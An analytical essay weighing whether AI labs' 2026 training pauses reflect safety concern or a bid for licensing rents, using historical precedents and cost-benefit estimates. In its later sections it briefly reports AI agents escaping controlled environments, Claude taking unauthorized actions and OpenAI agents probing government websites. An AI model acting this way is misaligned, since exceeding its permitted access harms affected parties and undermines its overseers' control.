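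Economists have looked for the gains in company data, with mixed results. Mark Mitchell and Harold Mulherin, in *Finessing the Political System* (1988), used an event study, which compares a company's share price movement around a piece of news with the movement expected from the wider market. Their results suggested that investors expected the ban to raise profits. Lamdin re-examined the question in *Event Studies of Regulation and New Results* (1999) and found no such gain. Event studies work best when news arrives on a single day, but investors had been reading about a possible ban since at least 1968.

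Eckard (1991), in *Competition and the Cigarette TV Advertising Ban*, compared market shares and other signs of competition before and after the ban. He concluded that the companies competed less once they couldn't advertise on the air, and found that their profits rose. Another study, *The Effect Of The 1971 Advertising Ban On Behavior* (1999), similarly found that advertising had stimulated competition before the ban without significantly affecting the demand for cigarettes. A before-and-after comparison can't fully separate the effects of the ban from those of other changes in the 1970s, such as the rise of low-tar brands, which cost less to make because they used less tobacco.

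The effect on smoking is also uncertain. Doron points out that total cigarette sales grew by an average of 2.5 percent a year in the five years after the ban. But Tremblay and Tremblay, in *Re-interpreting the effect of an advertising ban on cigarette smoking*, argue that a ban reduces smoking because it weakens competition and so raises prices. If they are right, the companies and public health could both have gained.

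The evidence of a profit motive is stronger for the cigarette companies than for DuPont, although share-price studies disagree about whether the companies did profit. A broker had forecast the gains before the companies offered to withdraw their commercials, and the companies rejected the broadcasters' plan to phase the commercials out over four years. Few people would have believed that the companies were acting out of concern about smoking.

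### Pesticides and expiring patents

A single company's decision nearly always has more than one possible explanation. In *For Safety or Profit?* (2020), the political scientist Rebecca Perlman looked for a pattern across many products and found that pesticide makers reported dangers in their own products as the patents expired. While a patent lasts, the maker has good reason to defend the product. Once it expires, rivals can sell cheap copies, and the original maker may do better if regulators restrict the old chemical and farmers switch to a newer one still under patent.

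The company gives up whatever the old product would still have earned, which the copies are already reducing. In return, a restriction hurts the makers of copies more than it hurts a company with a replacement to sell. Perlman's pattern is stronger evidence of motive than the DuPont story, because a company that acted only from concern would have no reason to wait for a patent to expire. It isn't conclusive, since people have also had longer to discover the dangers of a chemical that has been in use for the life of a patent. The danger may also be real even if the company reports it for profit.

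### Biologists with no market to protect

Unlike these companies, the scientists who paused some genetic experiments in 1974 had little to gain from the rule that followed. That July, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists worldwide to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They feared, among other things, that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might spread outside the laboratory. Researchers observed the halt until the following February, when scientists at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on precautions that would let most of the work resume. Federal guidelines followed in 1976.

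The signatories worked in a competitive field, and some were giving up time on their own experiments. The guidelines imposed precautions on their laboratories too. Unlike the trucking certificates Stigler described, which protected existing hauliers, the guidelines didn't reserve the field for those already in it. Academic biologists also had no customers to lose to newcomers.

The signatories weren't entirely disinterested. They may have hoped to avoid harsher laws by policing themselves. Two of them, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had also developed a basic technique for which their universities applied for a patent that November. But a patent on a research technique earns more when more laboratories use it, so a halt would tend to reduce its value.

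A delay of about seven months probably cost most of these laboratories little money, far less than DuPont's CFC business was worth. The delay is still better evidence of concern than DuPont's announcement. A pause rules out a cynical motive only if it costs more than the expected rent, and the biologists' expected rent was close to zero.

### How closely a paused lab fits the pattern

The three companies or groups of companies that gave up a product each gave up a weak one. DuPont's CFCs had thin margins, and generics or copies had undercut the old inhalers and pesticides. The companies also had something more profitable to sell instead, or good reason to think they soon would. The rule then hurt competitors that had only the old product more than it hurt them.

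A lab that halts its best new model gives up the product from which it probably expects to gain the most, and a licensing regime wouldn't give it a more expensive replacement to sell. The lab could keep selling its existing models, but if it paused alone, rivals' newer models would soon compete with them. Licensing might later burden start-ups more than the lab, as the CFC rules burdened small chemical producers, but until then the pause would mainly hurt the lab that paused.

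The resemblance is closer when the lab had little wish to release the model it halted, perhaps because the model cost too much to run, trailed a rival's or seemed likely to attract lawsuits. The lab could then present a commercial retreat as a sacrifice, much as DuPont won praise for leaving a business that brought in 2 percent of its sales. To judge how much the lab gave up, outsiders would need an estimate of what the model would have earned, and its benchmark scores would be a poor substitute.

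The cigarette companies are a closer precedent for a joint slowdown than DuPont, because they kept selling the same product and stopped competing through expensive commercials. Their case is therefore more relevant to Amodei's September essay, which called for coordination across the industry. The comparison is limited because cigarette commercials, by the industry's own account, were meant to move smokers between brands, whereas a better AI model can attract customers who had no use for the previous one. Labs that slowed down together would save on training, but they would also delay gaining those new customers.

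## How much a frontier lab could expect to gain from licensing

Economists worked out years later what the CFC and cigarette rules had been worth to companies. A lab has to guess the value of licensing before it decides whether to pause, and anyone who suspects the lab of pausing for profit has to guess it too. The guess matters because a pause is evidence of sincerity only if it costs the lab more than the expected rent, R.

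The leading labs would earn much of the money in the AI market without licensing, so the size of that market doesn't establish that R is enormous, though critics often treat it as if it did. A pause would also only make licensing more likely, so a lab can't count the whole value of a licence as a gain from pausing.

### Two estimates

Suppose licensing raises the licensed companies' combined profit by Π a year, and one lab gets a share s of that increase. The advantage erodes at a yearly rate d as competitors find ways round the rule, and the lab discounts future profits at a yearly rate r. The companies' extra profit, including all future years, is then worth Π / (r + d) today. If Π is $40 billion and the two rates add up to 25 percent, that is $160 billion, or four years' extra profit.

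The lab then has to ask how much of this depends on the pause. Δp is the amount by which the pause raises the chance of licensing, beyond what lobbying alone would achieve. Multiplying the parts together gives

R = Δp × s × Π / (r + d).

The following two cases use invented inputs for illustration. In the low case, a pause raises the chance of licensing by 5 percentage points and R is $2.4 billion. In the high case, a pause raises the chance by 30 points and R is $160 billion.

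| Input | Low estimate | High estimate | R if only this input moves from low to high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the chance of licensing, Δp | 5 points | 30 points | $14.4 billion |
| Extra yearly profit of the licensed companies, Π | $40 billion | $200 billion | $12 billion |
| Discounting plus erosion, r + d | 25% | 15% | $4 billion |
| The lab's share, s | 30% | 40% | $3.2 billion |
| All four together | R = $2.4 billion | R = $160 billion | $160 billion |

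The high estimate is 67 times the low one. Δp contributes a factor of six and Π a factor of five, while the other two inputs together contribute little more than a factor of two. So people who disagree about R mostly disagree about whether a pause would change the law and how much profit the law would add.

Even in the low estimate, a licence would be worth $48 billion to the lab, twenty times as much as R. That value alone does not show that Anthropic would pay anything close to $48 billion to pause. But a lab's leaders may overrate their influence, and an executive who wrongly believed the high estimate would have a strong financial reason to pause.

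### What the proposed rules would do to competitors

The extra profit depends on what a rule demands and which companies it covers. Amodei's November essay proposed five principles for a federal law, which *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes in detail. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and the government could block a release or an internal training run that posed an unacceptable risk. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as an employee.

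The other two principles concern speed. A company would have to wait about 60 to 90 days, or longer if the agency in charge extended the period, before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. The authorities could also stop the training or use of a model whose safety measures had not kept up with its abilities. The rules would cover only companies at or near the frontier, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

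Some of the licensing requirements would cost the leading labs little. Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the major labs already test their models before release and use outside testers. A challenger would have to build the same capacity from scratch. But any company that hopes to reach the frontier must spend vast sums on computing power anyway, so the tests would have to be very expensive or very slow to deter it. Mowshowitz also doubts that the risk reports would be hard to game, and he names xAI and Meta as companies that might try. If he is right, the reports would keep out very few rivals.

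The waiting period could hurt the leading labs most. Anthropic's 14-day version covers only models that advance the frontier. If Congress wrote the legal version the same way, a leading lab would wait two or three months, while a follower whose model only matched existing ones would not have to wait. A cynical leader would have little reason to ask for that. The power to stop models with inadequate safety measures looks more like a barrier to entry, because it could halt a challenger that had strong engineers but almost no safety staff. The size of the resulting rent would depend on how often the government used this power and against whom.

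Unlike licensing, the state laws that labs have supported probably produce no rent for the leading labs, except perhaps against a challenger about to grow large enough to be covered. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are transparency laws aimed at large developers. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes the aim as making developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents. No company needs permission under these laws to train or release a model.

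The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives, also puts heavier duties on bigger companies. According to the newsletter Policy Gradients, a developer that took in over $50 million and spent $1 billion or more on development would have to publish a safety framework and have an auditor certify that it followed the framework. Only a "very large" developer would need a specially licensed organisation to judge whether the framework was good enough. Under the bill's definitions, published by Rep. Trahan's office, the licences go to these auditing organisations, not to the labs.

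Auditors could still become a bottleneck. ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger AI rules, warns that the market for such audits would take years to develop. A leading lab that had already hired the few qualified auditors might then complete its audits faster than a newcomer. The bill would also replace state rules with what Rep. Obernolte's office calls a uniform national standard. This would save money for every company operating nationwide, whether or not it faced less competition.

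The proposal closest to full licensing is a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It would pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and would then require companies to get federal approval before deploying advanced systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). That could keep newcomers out very effectively. But the bill would also ban superintelligence forever, and *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence to include systems that match human abilities across a broad range of tasks, which are the systems frontier labs hope to sell. A lab might therefore lose far more from the ban than it earned in rents on the weaker models it could still offer.

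An extra $200 billion a year would therefore require an unusual law that kept serious competitors out while leaving the leaders free to build and sell their best models. None of the state laws comes close. Amodei's principles could come closer if regulators applied them leniently to the leaders and harshly to everyone else.

### What happened to concentration under European privacy law

A rule can favour large companies without excluding anyone, because customers may prefer a supplier they trust to comply. Researchers measured a similar effect when the European Union began enforcing its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in May 2018. The GDPR limits what companies may do with personal data and allows fines of up to 4 percent of worldwide revenue.

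Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the vendors that supply websites with advertising, hosting, visitor measurement and links to social media. They visited more than 27,000 sites repeatedly during 2018, through a connection that appeared to come from France, and recorded each site's vendors. A week after enforcement of the GDPR began, sites used 15 percent fewer vendors. Sites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, so the market became 17 percent more concentrated, and Google and Facebook gained most in relative terms.

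Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may have favoured large vendors because those vendors offered better products or carried less legal risk. An AI licensing law could have a similar effect. A hospital might choose a famous lab's model over a cheaper one from a newcomer that had passed the same tests, because it thought the famous lab was less likely to lose its approval.

By the end of 2018, the advantage had disappeared in most of the market and overall concentration had returned to its earlier level. In advertising, which regulators had scrutinised most closely, concentration rose by 25.3 percent at first and was still 6.3 percent higher at the end of the year. Regulators imposed no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so some websites may have gone back to their earlier practices. AI labs would find it harder to ignore a government that could block a model's release.

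The study can't be used to estimate Π, because Johnson and colleagues observed which vendors websites used but not what the vendors charged, and a large vendor can gain market share while the market shrinks. Use of privacy-compliance vendors more than doubled, which suggests that companies selling compliance services may collect part of the gains. Under an AI law, some of the gains might go to auditors.

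### Whether a pause would change the odds

A pause can make licensing more likely only if the political decision is close enough for the pause to change it. In late 2026 the White House was an obstacle to licensing. Trump rejected Amodei's September call for a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. He has also argued for lighter rules by citing the danger of China catching up, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

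Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections and take over in January 2027. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that Democrats would try to regulate AI and that the administration would veto anything they enacted. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so a pause would need votes from many Republicans. But Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, thought Republicans had seen the consequences of doing nothing and might cooperate on safety legislation.

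If she is right, though, a pause may not deserve much of the credit, because accidents and elections were creating pressure for regulation without any lab making a sacrifice. In September, a bipartisan group of ten House members urged their leaders to speed up AI oversight bills, citing agents that had escaped controlled environments, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors introduced it on 23 July, before Amodei's September essay and Anthropic's delay, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it as pending in committee in September.

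Labs can add to that pressure with little sacrifice and without pausing. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed the AI employees' petition in July, but it did not call for any company to slow down at the time, as Nolan notes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). Amodei also wrote in June that Anthropic intended to put substantial money behind its legislative proposals, and he credited the company with helping to pass the three state laws.

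A cynical lab would use these cheaper methods before it gave up any sales, so the pause should be credited only with what it adds to their effect. Suppose lobbying and open letters would raise the chance of licensing from 20 to 28 percent, and adding a pause would raise it to 30 percent. Δp is then 2 points instead of 10, and the low estimate of R falls to just under $1 billion.

A pause might persuade people who are unmoved by letters, because it costs the lab more. In the lobbying experiment by Potters and van Winden, receivers took the sender's preferred action about twice as often when the message was expensive. But receivers in that game had only one message to consider, while a senator also hears from rival companies, voters and the president.

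Δp could even be negative. Amodei announced Anthropic's delay in the same essay as his legislative principles, and Terry (2026) found in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the reception outside the company was unfavorable. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, complained that incumbents would write the rules and keep others out, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). We can't tell from such reactions how much was due to the delay and how much to the proposals, but they suggest that a pause could harden opposition if it comes with a request for legislation. A successful voluntary pause could also persuade legislators that companies will be careful without a law.

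Some of the benefit might come later, under a different president. Potential candidates for 2028 were already publishing AI plans in September 2026. But if the rent began three years after the pause, a lab with a 10 percent annual discount rate would value it about a quarter less, and would have to stay at the frontier until then. A 30-percentage-point rise in the chance of licensing seems hard to defend under these conditions. A five-point rise seems more plausible, though it might still be too high.

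### Rivals share the rent

Licensing would protect every company that obtained a licence, including those that never paused. In the low estimate, the pause creates $8 billion of expected rent for the licensed companies. The lab that paused collects $2.4 billion, and its rivals collect the other $5.6 billion while continuing to train and sell new models. In the high estimate, the rivals gain $240 billion and the lab that paused gains $160 billion.

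A cynical lab would therefore prefer a rival to do the pausing. Several cynical labs might wait for one another and never pause. This is less of a problem if few companies share the rent. Alberto argues that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate the frontier and that others will struggle to catch them. If only those two divided the rent, each might expect half. But Google would surely get a licence too. Freedom Bunker reported that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, and that Google says the last of them ranked first on an index of coding agents.

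A long pause can also reduce the pausing lab's own share. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. A lab that stopped for six months might be the third- or fourth-best company in the market by the time it received its licence, and customers would have less reason to pay it a premium.

Losing market share during a pause could wipe out the lab's gain from pausing, because the lab would also earn less from licensing that would have happened anyway. Suppose the chance of licensing is already 50 percent and a pause raises it to 55 percent, with the other inputs as in the low estimate. If the lab keeps its 30 percent share, its expected rent rises from $24 billion to $26.4 billion, a gain of $2.4 billion. If the pause cuts its share to 27 percent, its expected rent falls to about $23.8 billion, slightly less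 than if it had not paused, even before counting any losses in its ordinary business.

A lab's share is most at risk when licensing already looks likely. When licensing looks unlikely, the lab has little existing rent to lose, but it must overcome more opposition.

### How long the advantage would last

American licensing can't control every competing model. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with suitable computers can then run the model. A later law could forbid new releases but couldn't retrieve the copies people had already downloaded. Foreign companies could also keep training models. Amodei says American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones.

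That lead limits what a licensed lab can charge. If customers can get a model as good as last year's from a Chinese developer, or run one themselves, they will pay a licensed American lab a premium mainly for the past year's progress. Congress could protect the rent at home by keeping foreign models out of the American market, but customers elsewhere could still choose them. Testing and waiting periods would also slow licensed labs while unlicensed competitors caught up.

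Amodei's proposals address this. He wants to block exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, stop Chinese companies from using data centres remotely, protect model weights from theft and crack down on distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of someone else's. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, responded to his September essay by accusing him of seeking "regulatory monopolies". The same measures would make a slowdown safer if the worry is that authoritarian governments will build powerful AI first. A sincere lab and a cynical lab could both want them, the cynical one because they would reduce d.

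If r is 10 percent in both estimates, the low estimate implies that the advantage erodes at a rate d of 15 percent a year and halves in four to five years. In the high estimate, d is only 5 percent, and the advantage takes nearly 14 years to halve. That is a long time in an industry where leading labs measure their leads in months. In advertising after the GDPR, about three-quarters of the initial rise in concentration had disappeared within seven months, although weak enforcement may explain some of that.

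If d is instead 50 percent, meaning that half the advantage disappears about every 17 months, the high estimate falls from $160 billion to $40 billion. If Δp is also 5 points instead of 30, R falls to about $7 billion, even though the lab still gets 40 percent of an extra $200 billion a year. To get a rent in the hundreds of billions, critics have to assume both that a pause would greatly change the politics and that the resulting law would hold off competitors for a decade or more.

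### When the government turns on its licensees

So far the rent has been positive or zero, but it could also be negative, because an agency that can refuse permission to a newcomer can also refuse it to a market leader, as Anthropic found in June 2026.

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models unless it obtained an export licence. According to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company responded by switching the models off for its customers.

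Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, traces the export control order to a warning from a company, identified by CNN as Amazon, that had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was simple and that similar ones worked on other publicly available models. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, but allowed Mythos 5 back only for a vetted group of American organisations. Officials also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to a few approved partners at first. OpenAI complied but objected to making such a process permanent.

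These export controls and informal requests were not a licensing regime, but they show how quickly a government can remove a leading product from the market. Anthropic had particular reason to worry, because in March the defence secretary had labelled it a supply-chain risk, a designation generally reserved for companies linked to foreign adversaries. A cynical executive at Anthropic would have been unlikely to assume that this administration would use new licensing powers to protect the company.

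New laws could allow longer suspensions. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could halt the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, with renewal only on a new finding, according to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026). A lab that was the only one under a 90-day order could lose most of its lead.

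A lab that raises the alarm also can't be sure which law it will get. Suppose a pause makes a favourable licensing law 5 percentage points more likely, which adds $2.4 billion in the low estimate. If the pause also makes a ban on the lab's next generation of products 2 percentage points more likely, and the ban would cost the lab $150 billion, the expected loss is $3 billion, which exceeds the gain even before counting the cost of the pause itself. Politicians who favour strict licensing may also want the profits. Sen. Bernie Sanders has proposed a public fund that would share in AI companies' wealth (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from his Senate office).

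The summer's events could also make licensing more attractive, because a company that already faces sudden orders might prefer a law with published tests, deadlines and a right to object. Amodei asked in November for a well-defined administrative process that would avoid arbitrary and secretive decisions. Anthropic could benefit from such a process even if no competitor were excluded, but it could seek that benefit by lobbying, and its rivals would benefit too.

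### Rules that companies want for one another

A company can also want regulation because it would like to be more careful but can't rely on others to do the same. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how rules can make the companies they bind more profitable without keeping anyone out of the market. In its model, a developer builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine. Each decides how much to invest in the product, and they share the revenue.

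In the simplest version, revenue depends only on how safe the finished product is. Suppose two companies equally split revenue of 2 per unit of safety, and each pays the square of the amount of safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds half a unit and makes a profit of 0.75. Neither adds more because it would pay the full cost of the extra safety but keep only half the revenue from it.

Now suppose the law requires the developer to add one unit of safety and the finished product to reach two. Each company receives 2 and spends 1, for a profit of 1. Both are better off and the product is twice as safe. Each would like to promise the other that it will invest more, and the law makes that promise believable.

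Companies can also gain from a badly designed rule. If the law instead requires only that the specialist's finished product reach 0.9, the developer can stop spending on safety and leave the specialist to meet the standard. The developer's profit rises to 0.9 and the specialist's falls to 0.09, while the product becomes less safe than it was without regulation. Laufer and colleagues find that weak rules aimed only at specialists backfire in this way across a wide range of settings. A developer that asks the government to regulate uses of AI but not the underlying models may therefore have a financial motive even if the rule doesn't keep competitors out.

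The model describes business partners, not rival labs, so it supports only the general point that a rule can make cooperation possible. Rival labs have their own reasons to want a rule. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei, who wrote in September that some forms of coordination between labs are legally difficult and will need government support. Experts told Nolan that labs want neutral rules that apply to all of them at once and a way to verify compliance.

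A sincere lab would value such rules because they slow its rivals as well as itself, which reduces the danger much more than if it paused alone. If the rules led all the labs to spend less on racing one another, a cynical lab would add its savings to the regulatory rent when deciding whether to pause. It would have to multiply those savings by Δp too, since it could ask for the same rules while it kept training.

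## What a pause costs, what a lab can afford, and how investors reacted to one

Even the low estimate of the expected rent, $2.4 billion, would tempt a cynical lab if pausing cost it only $1 billion. The cost of a pause, C, therefore matters as much as the reward. It consists of delayed revenue, a smaller lead over rivals, idle computers, lost staff and slower research, minus whatever the lab earns from greater trust, easier recruitment or a better model. Anthropic's November 2026 delay is the best example for estimating these amounts, because the company had just opened its finances to investors to sell shares to the public.

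### What Anthropic stopped and what it continued

Anthropic postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve alignment (how reliably a model behaves as its makers intend). According to Rojas, Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if it had not made enough progress by January.

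Anthropic also delayed the general release of new frontier models until it had better software for detecting misuse, and limited the internal use of one frontier model until it had tested the model further. It waits 14 days before letting a new model help build successors. The wait doesn't apply to safety and security work, as Tech Trenches points out, and Anthropic decides for itself which work qualifies for that exemption.

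The company had already moved dozens of technical staff from building models to safety and security. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. This second group is about 2 percent of a workforce of roughly 5,300, but presumably a much larger share of the teams that build the models.

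Anthropic continued much of its work. It kept up its smaller research projects, which Amodei expected to recover "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. Customers could still buy every existing model, including two released on 9 November, three weeks before the announcement. "We called for pacing, not pausing," a senior product manager told CNBC, as quoted by Freedom Bunker.

Anthropic had apparently already disclosed the delay in the prospectus for its share sale, filed on 26 October. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* describes a passage among the risk factors in which Anthropic said it had delayed pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to strengthen its defences against theft. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) gives the same account. Neither article identifies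 the model, but the timing and the reason fit the delay that Amodei announced five weeks later. His essay added the January date and gave alignment as a second reason.

Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic described the same fact to investors as a risk before the listing and to everyone else as safety leadership afterwards. But it believes Anthropic really did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

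The prospectus doesn't show whether the delay was voluntary. One critic quoted by Freedom Bunker accused Anthropic of missing its schedule by six weeks and presenting the delay as moral restraint. If the run would have started late anyway, C was close to zero for Anthropic, because C counts only what a lab loses by choosing to wait.

### How much revenue six weeks could cost

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, 47 percent more than in the second, according to *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), a German investors' guide to the shares. If all growth stopped for six weeks and then resumed at the same rate, Anthropic would be earning at any later date what it would otherwise have earned six weeks earlier.

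If revenue grows 47 percent per 13-week quarter, six weeks of growth multiplies it by 1.47^(6/13), or about 1.19. A company delayed by six weeks would therefore have about 16 percent less revenue than it otherwise would, until the market stopped expanding and it could catch up.

The loss depends heavily on how fast Anthropic would otherwise have grown. The following figures start from third-quarter revenue and cover the next four quarters.

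| Growth per quarter | Shortfall in later revenue | Approximate revenue lost in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 47% | 16% | $32 billion |
| 20% | 8% | $9 billion |
| 10% | 4% | $4 billion |

The $32 billion figure is an upper bound on what Anthropic could lose if the delay only postponed its growth. The true figure is probably much smaller. Some growth comes from new customers for existing models, which the delay wouldn't postpone. The smaller research projects would also make up part of the lost time. The postponed model would have taken months to reach customers anyway, and growth may have slowed further by then, having already fallen from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third. Anthropic would also have spent some of the lost revenue on computing to serve customers, so it would lose less profit than revenue.

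Anthropic's sales depend heavily on new models, however. More than 80 percent of the latest quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Older products may not be able to sustain the company's growth by themselves.

As a rough guess, the delay would cost a little over $2 billion, assuming that revenue grows 20 percent a quarter, half of that growth depends on the postponed model, and half of the lost revenue would have been profit. That is close to the low estimate of the expected rent, so small changes in the assumptions determine whether a cynical lab would have found this delay worthwhile.

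### The lead, the computers and the staff

The calculation leaves out customers who switch to a rival and don't come back. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, a six-week delay would use up half of it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, links the company's slower third-quarter growth to a period when its models compared less well with rivals' models, though he also mentions seasonal demand and customers' concerns about data retention. If a weaker position reduced growth by 10 percentage points in one quarter, Anthropic would lose about $1.7 billion of revenue that quarter, and somewhat more in later ones because it would be growing from a smaller base.

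A week's delay also sets a lab back further when progress is fast. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent several weeks inside Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times). If the central estimate is right, a lab that stops for six weeks now gives up as much progress as it would once have made in twelve. METR thought about 80 percent of the acceleration probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI, so a lab that delays a new model also delays the help that model would give its researchers.

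The 14-day rule sets a lab's research back by less than 14 days, because researchers can still use the previous model. Suppose a new model would make their work 20 percent faster. During the wait they would make 14 days' progress instead of nearly 17, so the lab would fall less than three days behind. The delay is even smaller if researchers are already short of projects for the new model in its first two weeks.

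Anthropic rents some of its computing power from SpaceXAI. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports, quoting the prospectus, that Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December. If a pause left all of it unused for six weeks, Anthropic would spend about $4.3 billion on idle computers.

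Anthropic had little reason to leave its computing power unused, though. The company spent $5 billion on short-term computing power in the third quarter, and mainly blamed that expense for its operating loss. Computers that aren't training the next model can answer customers' requests, which reduces the need to rent more. For a company that short of capacity, postponing a training run might even save money in the first few weeks.

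The effect on staff could also raise or lower C. A pause may drive away researchers who want to build the most capable models, but it may also keep those who would otherwise leave because they worry about the danger. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in the months before the delay. If the company wanted to keep the rest, it had a business reason to slow down.

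### What a lab earns from being careful

An AI company can make money from safety if customers will pay for an AI system that makes fewer costly mistakes. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses how much of the value of that added safety the company receives. In the paper's model, one company supplies an AI system to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The chatbot reduces the agencies' costs but sometimes does damage, for example by giving a customer unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking.

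The supplier first decides how much safety training to do, then negotiates a fee with each agency. The agencies can add their own safety training before they compete for customers. A safer chatbot saves the agencies money, so they will pay the supplier more for it, even if nobody blames the supplier for the accidents. But the supplier collects only part of the savings through its fees. Tsoy finds that it may therefore invest less in safety than would maximize the industry's combined profits. The agencies generally invest more than the profit-maximizing amount, because each wants an advantage over the others.

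This suggests that some caution pays for itself, though not necessarily a six-week delay. If the extra work saved customers $2 billion and Anthropic captured half of that in higher fees, C would fall by $1 billion. These numbers are invented, and Tsoy's model is theoretical, so it offers no measured value to replace them. The model also deals with everyday errors, not catastrophes. A lab that spends its pause preventing a catastrophe may earn little from customers for that work, since the catastrophe would hurt them no more than anyone else.

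Protecting the weights has more obvious commercial value. A thief could run the model without paying to develop it, and a rival could use it to catch up. Even a cynical lab would therefore do some of this work, and the value of that work to the lab should be subtracted from the cost of the delay.

Anthropic wrote in a draft of its IPO prospectus that "the market will reward" reliable and trustworthy AI, but also that the returns on its safety spending were unclear (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). The company did not say how much it spent on safety. In a sample week in July, about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety work.

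A reputation for caution can also help a lab hire. Amodei writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited came because of a responsible practice it was known for. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in adopting the practice. He has an interest in telling this story, but it is plausible in an industry where a small number of researchers can choose among employers. A cynical company could therefore justify the cost of a pause as a way to recruit.

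Anthropic's first well-known delay shows how hard it is to judge such gains in advance. In the summer of 2022, when it had about 50 employees, it finished training its chatbot Claude and decided not to release it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later and started an investment boom. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* says the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, and that many people concerned about AI safety saw it as a sign of the company's commitment. Anthropic had raised more than $7 billion by the time of the profile, but nobody can say how much of this money it owed to its reputation.

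Those lost billions are also weaker evidence of sincerity than they seem, because nobody in the summer of 2022 knew how much a chatbot could earn. Amodei can't have knowingly given up all the money Anthropic ended up losing.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's two-week pause in August 2026 affected the later stages of training. A halt at that point delays sales sooner than a halt in pretraining, but two weeks is short. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* noted that OpenAI paused days after Anthropic had said it didn't need to pause work on its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report.

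The pause may have helped OpenAI keep its staff. Its head of safety systems and several others who had worked on safety or ethics had recently left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without the pause. If he was right, the pause cost OpenAI less than the value of two weeks' training, perhaps much less, since experienced researchers are hard to replace.

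Anthropic soon disclosed that it had stopped some work too. It had moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams had paused new features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Each team had to meet set security standards before returning to its old work. Customers wait longer for new features but get a more secure product, so part of the expense is maintenance the company might have needed anyway.

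Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that such slowdowns were a good first step but that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing. A lab that stops work without building better safeguards loses time without making its product safer.

OpenAI went further in late September. The Associated Press reported that it had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed government websites, and that it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reported that on 28 September OpenAI also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns.

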